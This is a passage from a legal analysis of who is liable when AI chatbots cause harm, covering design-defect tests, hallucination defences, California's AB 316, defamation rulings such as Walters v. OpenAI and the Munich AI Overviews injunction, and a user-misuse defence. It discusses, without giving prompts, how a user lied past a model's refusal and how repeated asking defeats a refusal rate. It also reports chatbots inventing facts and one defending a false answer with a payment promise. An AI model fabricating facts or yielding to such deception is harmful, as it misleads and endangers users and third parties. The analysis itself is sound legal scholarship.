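In a product liability claim, the woman would argue that the model's design was defective. Many states use a version of the test in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative has to be practical but doesn't have to be on the market already. A chatbot that refused every medical question would have prevented the injury, but it would also have withheld much useful information. Adding a dose lookup to the original chatbot is a more convincing alternative.

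The claimant must also show that the alternative model would probably have prevented her own injury. If both models fail to find the right answer equally often, a drop in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51% removes about 45% of the false answers. On those figures alone, someone misled by the older model could not show that the newer one would more likely than not have avoided misleading her. A drop from 59% to 4% removes about 93%. These figures are averages over many subjects, so putting her actual question to the alternative model many times would give better evidence.

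A developer may respond with the rule for unavoidably unsafe products, from comment k to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965). The rule covers products that are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". The comment's main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which often had serious side effects but protected people from an otherwise fatal disease. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives proper directions and warnings.

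Courts have applied comment k mainly to prescription drugs, vaccines and medical devices. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled out strict liability for the design of any prescription drug, while many other states decide the question product by product. A developer would first have to persuade a court to extend comment k to software.

The developer would then have to show that the danger was unavoidable. Doctors at the time could not provide the vaccine's protection without its side effects, but a hallucinated dose does nothing for the user. The developer's best reply is that users benefit from the model's range, and that a model that answers almost anything will sometimes be wrong. The trade-off results give this reply some support, but it becomes harder to defend when a comparable model answers as many questions correctly and guesses much less. Even if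 the developer succeeds, comment k does not protect it from a negligence claim.

The developer may also argue that its model met the state of the art. Sometimes this means only what other companies were doing, an argument that failed in *The T.J. Hooper*. In a stricter sense, it means the best anyone could have achieved with the knowledge of the time. Some states treat compliance with it as a defence and others as evidence. The European Union has a related exemption for defects that nobody could have discovered when the maker released the product.

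Someone injured in early 2025 cannot rely on a technique that researchers developed in late 2026. Courts usually judge a design as of the date of sale, which made sense for a product like a ladder, which the manufacturer could not change after selling it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it after release, so a plaintiff could argue that courts should use the date of the conversation instead. Otherwise a company could offer an outdated model for years and have a court judge it by the standards of its first release.

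### Where the argument still succeeds

A developer can still win with the hallucination argument if it was careful. Suppose the woman had asked about a rare drug interaction described in only one medical paper. The developer had tested the model on thousands of medical questions, connected it to a reference work that omitted the interaction, and trained it to decline to answer when unsure. The model still gave a confident false answer. Unless she can name another precaution that was worth taking, the developer did not breach its duty, and she bears the loss even though she did nothing wrong. Under tort law, a patient who suffers a rare complication despite a surgeon's care also bears the loss.

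The argument also has force against claims that require a guilty state of mind. Many states allow punitive damages only for malice or conscious disregard of a danger, and a single unexpected error is weak evidence of either. Company records would be stronger evidence if they showed that staff had reported for months that the model gave false doses and that managers had released it unchanged.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

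A bolder version of the argument blames the machine itself. The best-known attempt is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claim in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

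Moffatt paid C$794.98 for a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto and C$845.38 for another back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund. Moffatt claimed C$880.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (14 February 2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The phrase "separate legal entity" comes from tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who used it to describe what this argument amounted to. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of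 the airline's website.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02.

The case is famous, but it offers limited support for hallucination claims. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions do not bind American courts, and neither side had a lawyer. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so nobody established that a language model invented the policy. An employee may have written the wrong text into a script. The airline was also a deployer, and it owed a duty of care because of its relationship with a paying customer.

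Rivers' reasoning on breach was brief too. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but did not say what it should have done. The airline offered no evidence of testing or monitoring. A developer with such evidence would be in a stronger position, even in the same tribunal.

Schneier and Sanders defend the result by pointing to incentives. They argue that because a company is liable when its human writers or agents make mistakes, excusing the mistakes of AI would give it a reason to replace people with less reliable machines. They accept that liability may make some uses of AI unprofitable. Their argument is strong against a company that disowns its chatbot altogether, but it does not show that the company should pay for every error. A business is often not liable when its human adviser takes reasonable care but still gives a wrong answer.

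### California's AB 316

California has rejected this defence by statute. The governor signed AB 316 on 13 October 2025, and on 1 January 2026 it took effect, adding section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section has three subdivisions (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 316*, 2025).

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. This definition easily covers chatbots and, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), also covers search engines and social media algorithms.

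Under subdivision (b), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts reads the three verbs as covering the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that deploys it. The verbs also seem to cover an individual user, so the attacker in Case B could not blame the model for planning his break-in.

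Subdivision (c) still lets a defendant raise "any other affirmative defense", including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A developer can therefore blame a user for a jailbreak, or a deployer for removing a safeguard. It would have difficulty presenting its own model as the other "entity", because subdivision (b) rules that out.

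The third subdivision was a late addition. An earlier version of the bill contained only the ban, and two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present evidence against them. The Senate later amended the bill anyway. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor, the amendments ended the opposition.

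The statute probably changes few results. The Assembly committee wrote that the defence did not appear to have been used in California and was unlikely to succeed there. The Children's Advocacy Institute nevertheless expected the statute to make AI companies more careful and to reduce litigation, because defendants could no longer spend years contesting an open question. The statute does not address injuries that occurred before 2026, and Civil Code provisions are generally not retroactive unless expressly made so.

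### Whether AB 316 bars the hallucination argument

AB 316 does not mention hallucinations, and whether it bars a developer from citing one as a defence depends on what the developer uses it to argue. In Case A, the developer might plead that the model invented the dose by itself and that the company therefore did not cause the injury. The statute forbids that argument, even if the developer calls the event a hallucination.

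The developer might instead plead that it tested the model on dose questions, connected it to a medical reference, and could not reasonably have done more. This plea denies breach, and the statute should not affect it because it concerns what people at the company did. The drafting is slightly awkward, since subdivision (c) mentions affirmative defences, causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, but not evidence of reasonable care. But the statute bans only one argument, and the Senate committee expected defendants to keep contesting each element of the claim. Baker Botts also concludes that companies can rely on their testing and safeguards.

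A claim that nobody could have foreseen the output is harder to classify. The Assembly committee quoted an earlier analysis that predicted defendants would say their AI had "acted unforeseeably", and described this as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". But the legislature then added subdivision (c), which expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. The final text should count for more than a comment on an earlier draft. On a reasonable reading, the developer may present evidence of what it knew and could have predicted, but may not use the model's independence as an excuse in itself.

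The Children's Advocacy Institute compared the rule to a dog-bite case, in which a careless owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. In many states the owner can still argue that the dog had never shown any sign of being dangerous. The equivalent argument is weaker for a developer, because language models have been producing false statements in public for years. The developer would have to show that this particular kind of error was unexpected, for example because the model had answered thousands of similar dose questions correctly in testing.

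## Court rulings on false statements and disclaimers

Most court rulings on hallucinations concern damaged reputations, not bodily injuries. Judges have had to decide whether a developer is careless simply because it releases a model that sometimes invents facts. They have also considered whether a disclaimer, such as a warning about mistakes under the chat window, protects the developer. The woman in Case A, who took a painkiller dose that a chatbot had invented, would face both questions.

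### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host who advocates for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court. A journalist named Riehl had been writing about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the summary falsely described the complaint as a fraud and embezzlement case against Walters. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious. Within 90 minutes he knew that ChatGPT had made the accusation up, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

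On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI. Summary judgment ends a case without a trial, and a judge can grant it when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. Cason found that the claim failed on defamatory meaning, fault and damages, and that failing on any one of these would have been enough to defeat it.

The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, and OpenAI had shown him repeated disclaimers. The lawsuit was also more recent than the model's training data, and Riehl himself had not believed the accusation.

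Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason replied that this would make a developer liable for any mistaken output, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not call anyone to contradict this. Cason also classified Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove knowledge or recklessness, not just negligence.

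Walters conceded in his deposition that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, which Georgia law required.

The ruling gives other developers only limited help, although Gibson Dunn, one of the law firms that represented OpenAI, says that Cason adopted all of its arguments. Cason's reason for rejecting the negligence argument is sound, because almost every useful product sometimes fails and its maker usually knows it. But she held only that Walters had not identified a better precaution, not that OpenAI's were adequate in every respect. The woman in Case A could identify one, a lookup in a medical reference, and have an expert testify to its cost. According to Eric Goldman's blog, a test based on industry practice also favours OpenAI, since the largest company more or less sets the industry's standard.

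The holding on meaning depends heavily on Riehl, an experienced user with inside knowledge of the foundation. The disclaimers were only one of several reasons for him to doubt the summary. Someone who had never heard of Walters might have believed it. *Walters* is also a single trial court's decision, which judges in other states need not follow.

### Starbuck v. Google

Google relied on the Georgia decision in *Walters* when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Robby Starbuck's suit. Adams refused on 24 July 2026 and explained why *Walters* did not help Google.

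Starbuck is suing Google for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced, and Google does not contend that any of them is true. On the day he sued, a Google spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an older chatbot, "that we addressed in 2023", but Starbuck dates all 22 statements between 14 August and 17 October 2025.

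Google argued that its disclaimers would stop any reasonable person from relying on the output and also counted against any finding of malice. Adams declined to consider the disclaimers yet. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer and Google had not filed one as an exhibit, so the court could not tell how prominent the disclaimer was, what it said, or whether people who asked about Starbuck had seen it. In *Walters*, OpenAI had established such facts with evidence before the judge ruled.

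Adams also found that Delaware law is easier on plaintiffs on one point. Starbuck does not have to prove that anyone believed the statements, only that a third party would understand them as defamatory. Riehl's disbelief, which counted against Walters in Georgia, would therefore matter less in Delaware.

The main factual difference is that Starbuck says he complained. He posted about the false statements on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him. He sent two letters, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department before the first of the 22 statements. After a specific complaint, a developer may no longer be able to say that nobody at the company knew about the error.

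Starbuck will eventually have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was true. Much depends on what his letters said, and the court has not seen them. Google objects that he wrote to its lawyers and not to the engineers, but Adams would not assume that the legal department has no role in policing what the chatbots produce.

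Starbuck also cites the chatbot's own output as evidence, alleging that it said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google argued that he could not call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on this statement. Adams let the allegation stand because the chatbot might have tracked its users and reported the number correctly. Unless Google's own records confirm the figure, though, it is poor evidence, because precise figures with no visible source are typical of hallucinations.

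The ruling decides little about who should win. In Delaware a complaint survives if success is possible, a lower standard than the federal courts apply. Google had also assumed, for its motion, that a chatbot's output can be defamatory. The case can now go to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has stronger evidence of loss than Walters had. Its case concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Late in 2024 the company's sales staff noticed customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had learned from Google that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices, but the government had never sued it.

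The company filed its complaint on 11 March 2025, alleging that Google cited numerous sources for the claim and that none of them contained it. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the information was false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, but no court has tested these figures.

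So far the parties have mainly fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025. On 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports. Bryan did not rule on whether Google had defamed anyone.

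The Volokh Conspiracy calls this case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company suing Google does not appear to be a public figure and can point to tangible losses. If the court agrees that the company is a private plaintiff, Google could be liable for carelessness even if it did not know the claim was false. The cancelled contracts would also be evidence against a defence based on disclaimers. If ordinary customers gave up a purchase because of an AI Overview, it is hard to argue that no reasonable reader would take one as fact.

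### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) went further and ordered Google to stop making such statements. It granted the interim injunction to a publishing house and its subsidiary on 28 May 2026. The injunction does not award money, but Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

On 20 January 2026, someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google. Autocomplete offered to add the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and listed the features of the alleged scam. It ended with advice not to pay unjustified bills. The source it cited most prominently was a law firm's article that warned about a different company and did not mention the publisher.

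The publisher's lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. By the time the court ruled, Google was showing different overviews, with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

Google argued that it only ran a search engine. Under German case law, a search engine is generally liable for other people's web pages only after someone has alerted it to an obvious legal violation. The court did not apply that rule, because it regarded the overview as Google's own statement. The overview answered the question in its own words, organised the material under its own headings and added advice. Above all, it contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced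 the AI, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it.

The court also distinguished AI Overviews from ordinary search results on practical grounds. Germany's highest civil court had protected search engines partly because nobody could use the internet without them and partly because they cannot investigate every page they list. People can use the internet without AI Overviews, and Google can compare an overview with the pages it is based on.

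Google also argued that users could check the linked sources and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users could check, but held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page, and an AI Overview is just as self-contained. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

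The label "Overview with AI" did not help Google either, because nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable. The court therefore did not have to decide whether a clear warning beside the text would have changed the outcome. Its reasoning about further research suggests that a general warning would not have been enough, but a later court could distinguish the case on this point.

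The court also worried that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, the publisher would often have nobody to sue. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the accusations, and Google could leave the overview in place whenever the falsehood became clear only after a careful check. American courts have not adopted this reasoning, but the difficulty exists in any country, because a hallucination, unlike a defamatory article listed in search results, has no separate author for the victim to sue.

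The ruling did not depend on fault. German law allows an injunction against anyone who unlawfully interferes with another's rights, whether or not they were careless, so hallucination was no defence to the claim. The model's unpredictability even counted against Google. When the company said the injunction was unnecessary because the text had already disappeared, the court replied that Google could not rule out its return. If the publisher sued for damages, it would normally have to prove intent or negligence, and Google could then present evidence of its precautions.

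The court gave little weight to free speech. It treated some of the accusations as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. But it reasoned that an opinion produced by an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction, and that Google was mainly pursuing a business interest. Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt about algorithms in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability very unusual. The theory may not survive an appeal. *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google said on 12 June it would appeal, and Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the ruling was not yet final.

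A jailbreak argument would have been difficult in this case, since Google's own software had suggested the search term. German judges may be open to such an argument where the facts differ. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), a Munich copyright ruling held the operators of a language model liable for infringing outputs because they controlled the process. A user can take over that control by provoking the output, but not by typing a simple prompt.

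### Rulings from Berlin and Frankfurt

Four days after the Munich ruling, the Berlin Regional Court II ruled for Google in another case about AI Overviews. A perfume company complained that the overviews named its brands while recommending cheaper "scent twins" and linking to their sellers. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication, and that users would see the text as a search format based on other websites.

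Lawyers disagree about how far the two decisions conflict. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), finds "markedly different views" of the search engine's role and thinks the Berlin court's view is closer to how AI-assisted search works in practice. SKW Schwarz, in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), considers the decisions compatible because both courts asked whether the output looked like a search result or an independent statement. The second reading is more convincing for hallucinations. In the Berlin case, a link to a matching search result supported each statement, whereas in the Munich case the linked pages did not contain the worst accusations. The question in trademark law is also narrower than in defamation law.

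Grünecker suggests that the Munich court's comments on complaints may matter more than its theory of authorship. The court said a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but left this open because the publisher had complained. It did decide that after a complaint the duty would cover more than obvious violations. A company in Google's position would have to compare the disputed text with its sources after each complaint.

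The Frankfurt Regional Court ruled on a case about Google's AI Overviews in September 2025. An association of doctors had challenged an overview about a surgical procedure under competition law. The court accepted that false medical information in an overview could in principle be an abuse of Google's market power, but rejected the application because it did not consider this overview false when read as a whole.

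### The Hangzhou campus case

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took almost the opposite approach to the Munich court's. A user asked an AI app about a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the app's replies defended the answer, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

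The court dismissed the claim in December 2025. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, and that the company had not promised through it to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a university. Air Canada was liable in *Moffatt* for its chatbot's answer about the airline's own fares, but nobody could reasonably expect a software company to pay that sum for such an error.

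The court then treated the app as a service and applied fault liability, so the user had to prove that the developer had been careless. The court held that the developer had to keep out content that the law prohibits, tell users clearly that the output might be wrong, and use the technical measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable. The developer had to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy but did not have to guarantee it. The court found that the developer had met these duties and that the user had not shown any loss caused by the false answer.

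The hallucination defence succeeded here in its proper form, as evidence that the developer had taken care. That evidence included the disclaimer and technical measures. But little was at stake, and a user who had taken a wrong dose of medicine because of a false answer could easily have shown an injury. On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued Opinions on fault, notice and users who deliberately induce harmful output, giving judges across the country guidance relevant to both the hallucination and jailbreak defences.

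### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer may change what a reader takes an output to mean, show that the developer took care, or warn a user not to rely on the answer. It can succeed for one of these purposes and fail for another.

A disclaimer's effect on meaning matters mostly in defamation, where the harm depends on what other people believe. If every reader knows that a statement is probably fiction, it damages nobody's reputation. This is why OpenAI's disclaimer to Riehl, the reader, could count against Walters, the subject of the statement. But the argument weakens as people come to rely on AI for facts. A developer that tells a court no reasonable person would believe its model has to explain why it advertises the model as a research tool.

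A disclaimer can be evidence that a developer took care, or that it knew its model was unreliable. Walters argued that OpenAI's constant warnings proved it knew its statements were unreliable, and that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware of circulating false information (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). Cason counted the warnings in OpenAI's favour. Her view is better on malice, because knowing that a model makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular statement is false. Walters' argument is stronger in an ordinary negligence case, because the warnings show that the developer foresaw false answers, and a jury may ask why it did not do more to prevent them.

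A warning is also a weak substitute for a safer design. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a maker should remove a danger when it reasonably can, rather than leave a substantial risk in place and warn about it. If the developer in Case A could have added a dose lookup cheaply, a warning about possible mistakes would not excuse leaving it out.

To be useful as a warning, a disclaimer has to be specific. The woman cannot tell from "AI can make mistakes" which answers are dangerous or how wrong they may be, and she sees the same line under a recipe and under a dose. The answer may also undo the warning, since the model gave an exact figure and cited a leaflet as its source. A message next to the figure telling her to check the packet before taking any medicine would be a much stronger warning. If she ignored it, the developer could argue that she was partly to blame.

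Someone who never used the model received no warning from it. Suppose the woman had asked about her young son's fever and given him the dose. The disclaimer might support an argument that she should have checked the dose, but it would not show that her son was careless. He also would not have agreed to any waiver of liability in the terms of use, and a contract generally binds only the people who make it. The woman attacked in Case B is in the same position. A warning about accuracy would also be irrelevant to her case, because the plan that the model gave her attacker was dangerous because it worked.

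Bodily injury also changes what a court can infer from a disclaimer. The woman in Case A is in hospital because she believed a false output, while the reader in *Walters* was not misled and no harm followed. The developer can argue that her belief was unreasonable, but not that the false statement had no effect. It could try to rely on a clause in its terms of use that excludes liability for injuries. Under the Restatement, such clauses do not defeat a valid product liability claim for harm to a person caused by a new product, and European product liability law does not let a producer exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. Rules on waivers of negligence claims vary by state, and many courts refuse to enforce such waivers where the public interest is strong, as the California Supreme Court did with a hospital's waiver in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963).

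## The argument that the user misused the model

In Case B, the plan the model gave the attacker was accurate, so the developer cannot call it a hallucination. The developer can instead blame the attacker, since the model had refused him once and he lied to get an answer.

As a defence to the injured woman's claim, the argument has four premises:

1. The user got around the model's safeguards.
2. The terms of use, the contract a user accepts when opening an account, forbade this.
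3. The developer therefore did not intend the use and could not have foreseen it.
4. The user alone therefore caused the harm.

Both uses of "therefore" can be challenged. A company may forbid something because it expects people to do it, and others can be at fault as well as the user.

Whether the user got around a safeguard is a question of fact. The developer should be able to point to a refusal in the chat log, or show by testing that the model would have refused the plain request.

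*Product Liability and Safety 2026* (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026) describes two defences in American law that might apply, unforeseeable misuse and material alteration. The first defeats a claim if the plaintiff used the product in a way the maker could not foresee and that use caused the injury. The second defeats a claim if the product materially changed after leaving the defendant's control and the change caused the injury. The woman in Case B never used the model, so the developer cannot accuse her of misuse. It has to argue that the attacker's misuse shows either that the model had no defect or that any defect did not cause her injury.

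### Unintended and unforeseeable uses

Under comment p to section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, misuse may show that the product was not defective or that a defect did not cause the injury, or it may reduce the damages, but it does not automatically bar a claim. According to Fischer (1979), misuse most often negates the defect. In Compliance Magazine's *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* explains that a maker must still design against and warn of misuse that it can reasonably foresee.

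Under comment p, however, some conduct is "so unreasonable, unusual, and costly to avoid" that the maker need not guard against it. In the Restatement's example, a student climbs to the top bar of a chair's back to reach a high shelf, and the chair tips over. The maker did not have to design a chair that would stay upright. Any chair maker would expect someone to stand on the seat to change a light bulb, though, even if that is also an unintended use.

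The Fifth Circuit decided *LeBouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980) on the difference between unintended and unforeseeable uses. In June 1976, Shelby Leleux was driving his new Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles per hour on a Louisiana back road when the tread came off a rear tyre. The crash killed him and seriously injured his passenger. Goodyear had designed and tested the tyre for a maximum safe speed of about 85 miles per hour. Ford, which made the car, knew that it could exceed the safe speed of its tyres. The owner's manual said that continuous driving above 90 required high-speed tyres, but it did not say whether the car had them.

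Ford argued that such speeds were not a normal use of the car. Judge Reavley agreed that they were not routine or intended, but under Louisiana law at the time, "normal use" included every reasonably foreseeable use. Ford had given the car a 425-horsepower engine and marketed it to young drivers, so it should have expected some of them to drive very fast. Speeding was illegal, but Reavley wrote that it would be "blinking reality" to hold that Ford could not have expected drivers to do it from time to time.

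The injured man in Case C could make a similar argument about marketing. If the developer advertises its model as a partner for writing fiction, it can hardly claim that a request for help with a story was unforeseeable. The terms of use may forbid questions about self-harm, but a forbidden use can still be foreseeable, just as speeding is foreseeable despite speed limits.

*LeBouef* is less useful against someone who deliberately defeats a safeguard. Leleux deceived nobody, and the car had no speed limiter for him to disable. Louisiana has also since replaced the rule. The Fifth Circuit later explained that the state's product liability statute covers only uses that the maker should expect of an ordinary person in similar circumstances. A developer could argue that ordinary people do not jailbreak chatbots.

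The developer would find it harder to argue that jailbreaks are unforeseeable in general. Testers keep finding ways past the safeguards of new models, and developers say that no safeguard stops every attempt. The developer in Case B may not have predicted the attacker's exact words, but courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the general kind of event. Its better argument, based on the limit in comment p, is that preventing this particular deception would have cost too much or made the model refuse too many honest security consultants.

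### Machine guards

Developers can find more support in cases about industrial machines. In 1971, Gerald Robinson, aged 17, had worked for about three weeks at Plastic Jewel, a New York company, when a moulding machine closed on his hand. The machine's maker, Reed-Prentice, had fitted a safety gate that kept hands out while the machine was running. Plastic Jewel had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window so that it could mould beads onto a continuous cord, and Robinson's hand went through that hole.

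Reed-Prentice knew about this practice because its representatives had seen the same holes in two other machines at the plant, but it had refused to redesign the gate. A jury assigned it 40% of the liability, and the New York Court of Appeals reversed the verdict in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). The court held that a maker is not liable when someone substantially modifies a product after sale and the modification causes the injury. It did not matter that the modification was foreseeable, because the employer had been "consciously bypassing built-in safety features". The court added that a maker need not design a product "whose safety features may not be circumvented", and an AI developer could use that wording almost unchanged in its own defence.

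The same court limited this protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Class 10*. Luis Liriano, also 17, lost his right hand and lower forearm in a grocery store's meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard but no warning, and the store had removed the guard. Hobart learned that many buyers removed the guards, and in 1962 it began putting warnings on its grinders. The court held that the maker of a modified product may still be liable for failing to warn, even if *Robinson* rules out a design claim. It reasoned that a warning costs much less than a tamper-proof machine, and that the maker is in the best position to learn how customers alter its products.

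According to Bowbeer and Killoran, a federal appeals court then decided in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* that Hobart could be liable even if the grinder's danger was obvious. A worker may know that a grinder can take off his hand without knowing that he should use it with a guard.

*Liriano* is more useful to someone who uses a chatbot from which a deployer has stripped the safeguards than to the attacker or the woman in Case B, because that user, like Liriano, may not know that a safeguard ever existed. The ruling would not help the attacker if he injured himself and sued. The New York court said that a warning may be superfluous for someone who helped remove a safety device whose purpose was obvious, and the attacker had already learned from the model's refusal that his request was dangerous. The ruling would not help the woman much, because any warning would have gone to her attacker.

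Other states have different rules. In Missouri, a seller is not liable for a modification that makes a safe product unsafe, even if the modification was foreseeable. In *Jones v. Ryobi* (1994), an appeals court applied this rule to a printing press with a missing guard. The dissenting judge pointed out that one witness said nearly 98% of the machines he had come across lacked their safety covers.

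In Arizona, a modification to a product defeats a claim against its maker only if the modification was unforeseeable. Patrick Anderson lost his right arm in a bottle-making machine from which someone had removed guards held on by three small screws. The evidence suggested that workers removed them to clear hardened plastic without stopping production. In *Anderson v. Nissei* (1999), the appeals court reinstated a $3.25 million verdict that put 21% of the fault on the maker, 25% on Anderson and the rest on his employer.

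The New York Court of Appeals' *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014) made *Robinson* harder for sellers to use. A farmer had removed the plastic safety shield from a post-hole digger after years of use had broken it. He then lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm when her jacket caught in it. The court held that *Robinson* does not automatically protect the seller if the safety feature was badly designed. The jury had awarded about $8.8 million, assigning 30% of the liability to the farmer and most of the rest to the companies that made and sold the digger.

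Judge Smith dissented. The farmer had ignored the warnings and decided not to buy a new $40 shield, and Smith thought a rule that protected only careful makers would be meaningless, since a careful maker would win anyway. His objection has some force, but the majority's rule suits language models better. Otherwise a developer could add a token safeguard that anyone could bypass, and escape liability when a user bypassed it.

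### How far a safeguard resembles a guard

A model's safeguard, like a machine guard, comes with the product and keeps the user away from a known danger. Someone who defeats either one usually knows that the maker wanted it to stay in place. If the maker were liable for every such act, it could have to pay for almost any injury involving its product, which was the New York court's concern in *Robinson*.

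But a jailbreak usually does not modify the model. Plastic Jewel's machine had a hole in its gate, whereas the model in Case B was the same after the conversation as before. The attacker only typed text, as every chatbot user does. He was more like a worker who reaches around a guard than one who cuts through it. The distinction matters in New York because, as the Court of Appeals noted in *Hoover*, foreseeability is irrelevant when someone modifies a safety device but relevant to other misuse. A developer would reply that the word "bypassing" in *Robinson* covers deception as well as physical alteration. But the holding concerns a modification that "substantially alters the product".

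The court in *Robinson* also assessed the maker's duty as of the moment the product left its hands, because a manufacturer cannot monitor every machine after selling it. Reed-Prentice could only write to its customer to complain. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it, and can look for suspicious conversations, close accounts and repair a safeguard once it learns of a weakness.

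The machine's safety gate was also more reliable than a model's safeguards. The moulding machine could not have injured Robinson while its gate was intact. A model may refuse a dangerous request most of the time but occasionally comply, even when the user has not tried to get around its safeguards. A developer would therefore struggle to prove that its product was safe until the user interfered.

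New York recognises an exception for products that the maker deliberately designed for use without a safety feature. The exception could apply to a developer that lets business customers switch off its filters, but the developer could respond that some customers, such as a medical publisher, have good reasons to do so.

### From an innocent question to a retrained model

The misuse defence is stronger the more effort and dishonesty the user needed to get the output. It does not apply in Case A, where the woman asked an ordinary question about a painkiller and bypassed no safeguards.

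Another user might repeat a question until the model answers it. He would know from the refusals that the developer did not want him to have the answer, but people often ask again when they do not get what they want. The safeguard is also weak against repetition. If the model refuses a request 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The developer could foresee this, and could have the system end the conversation or alert staff after a run of refusals.

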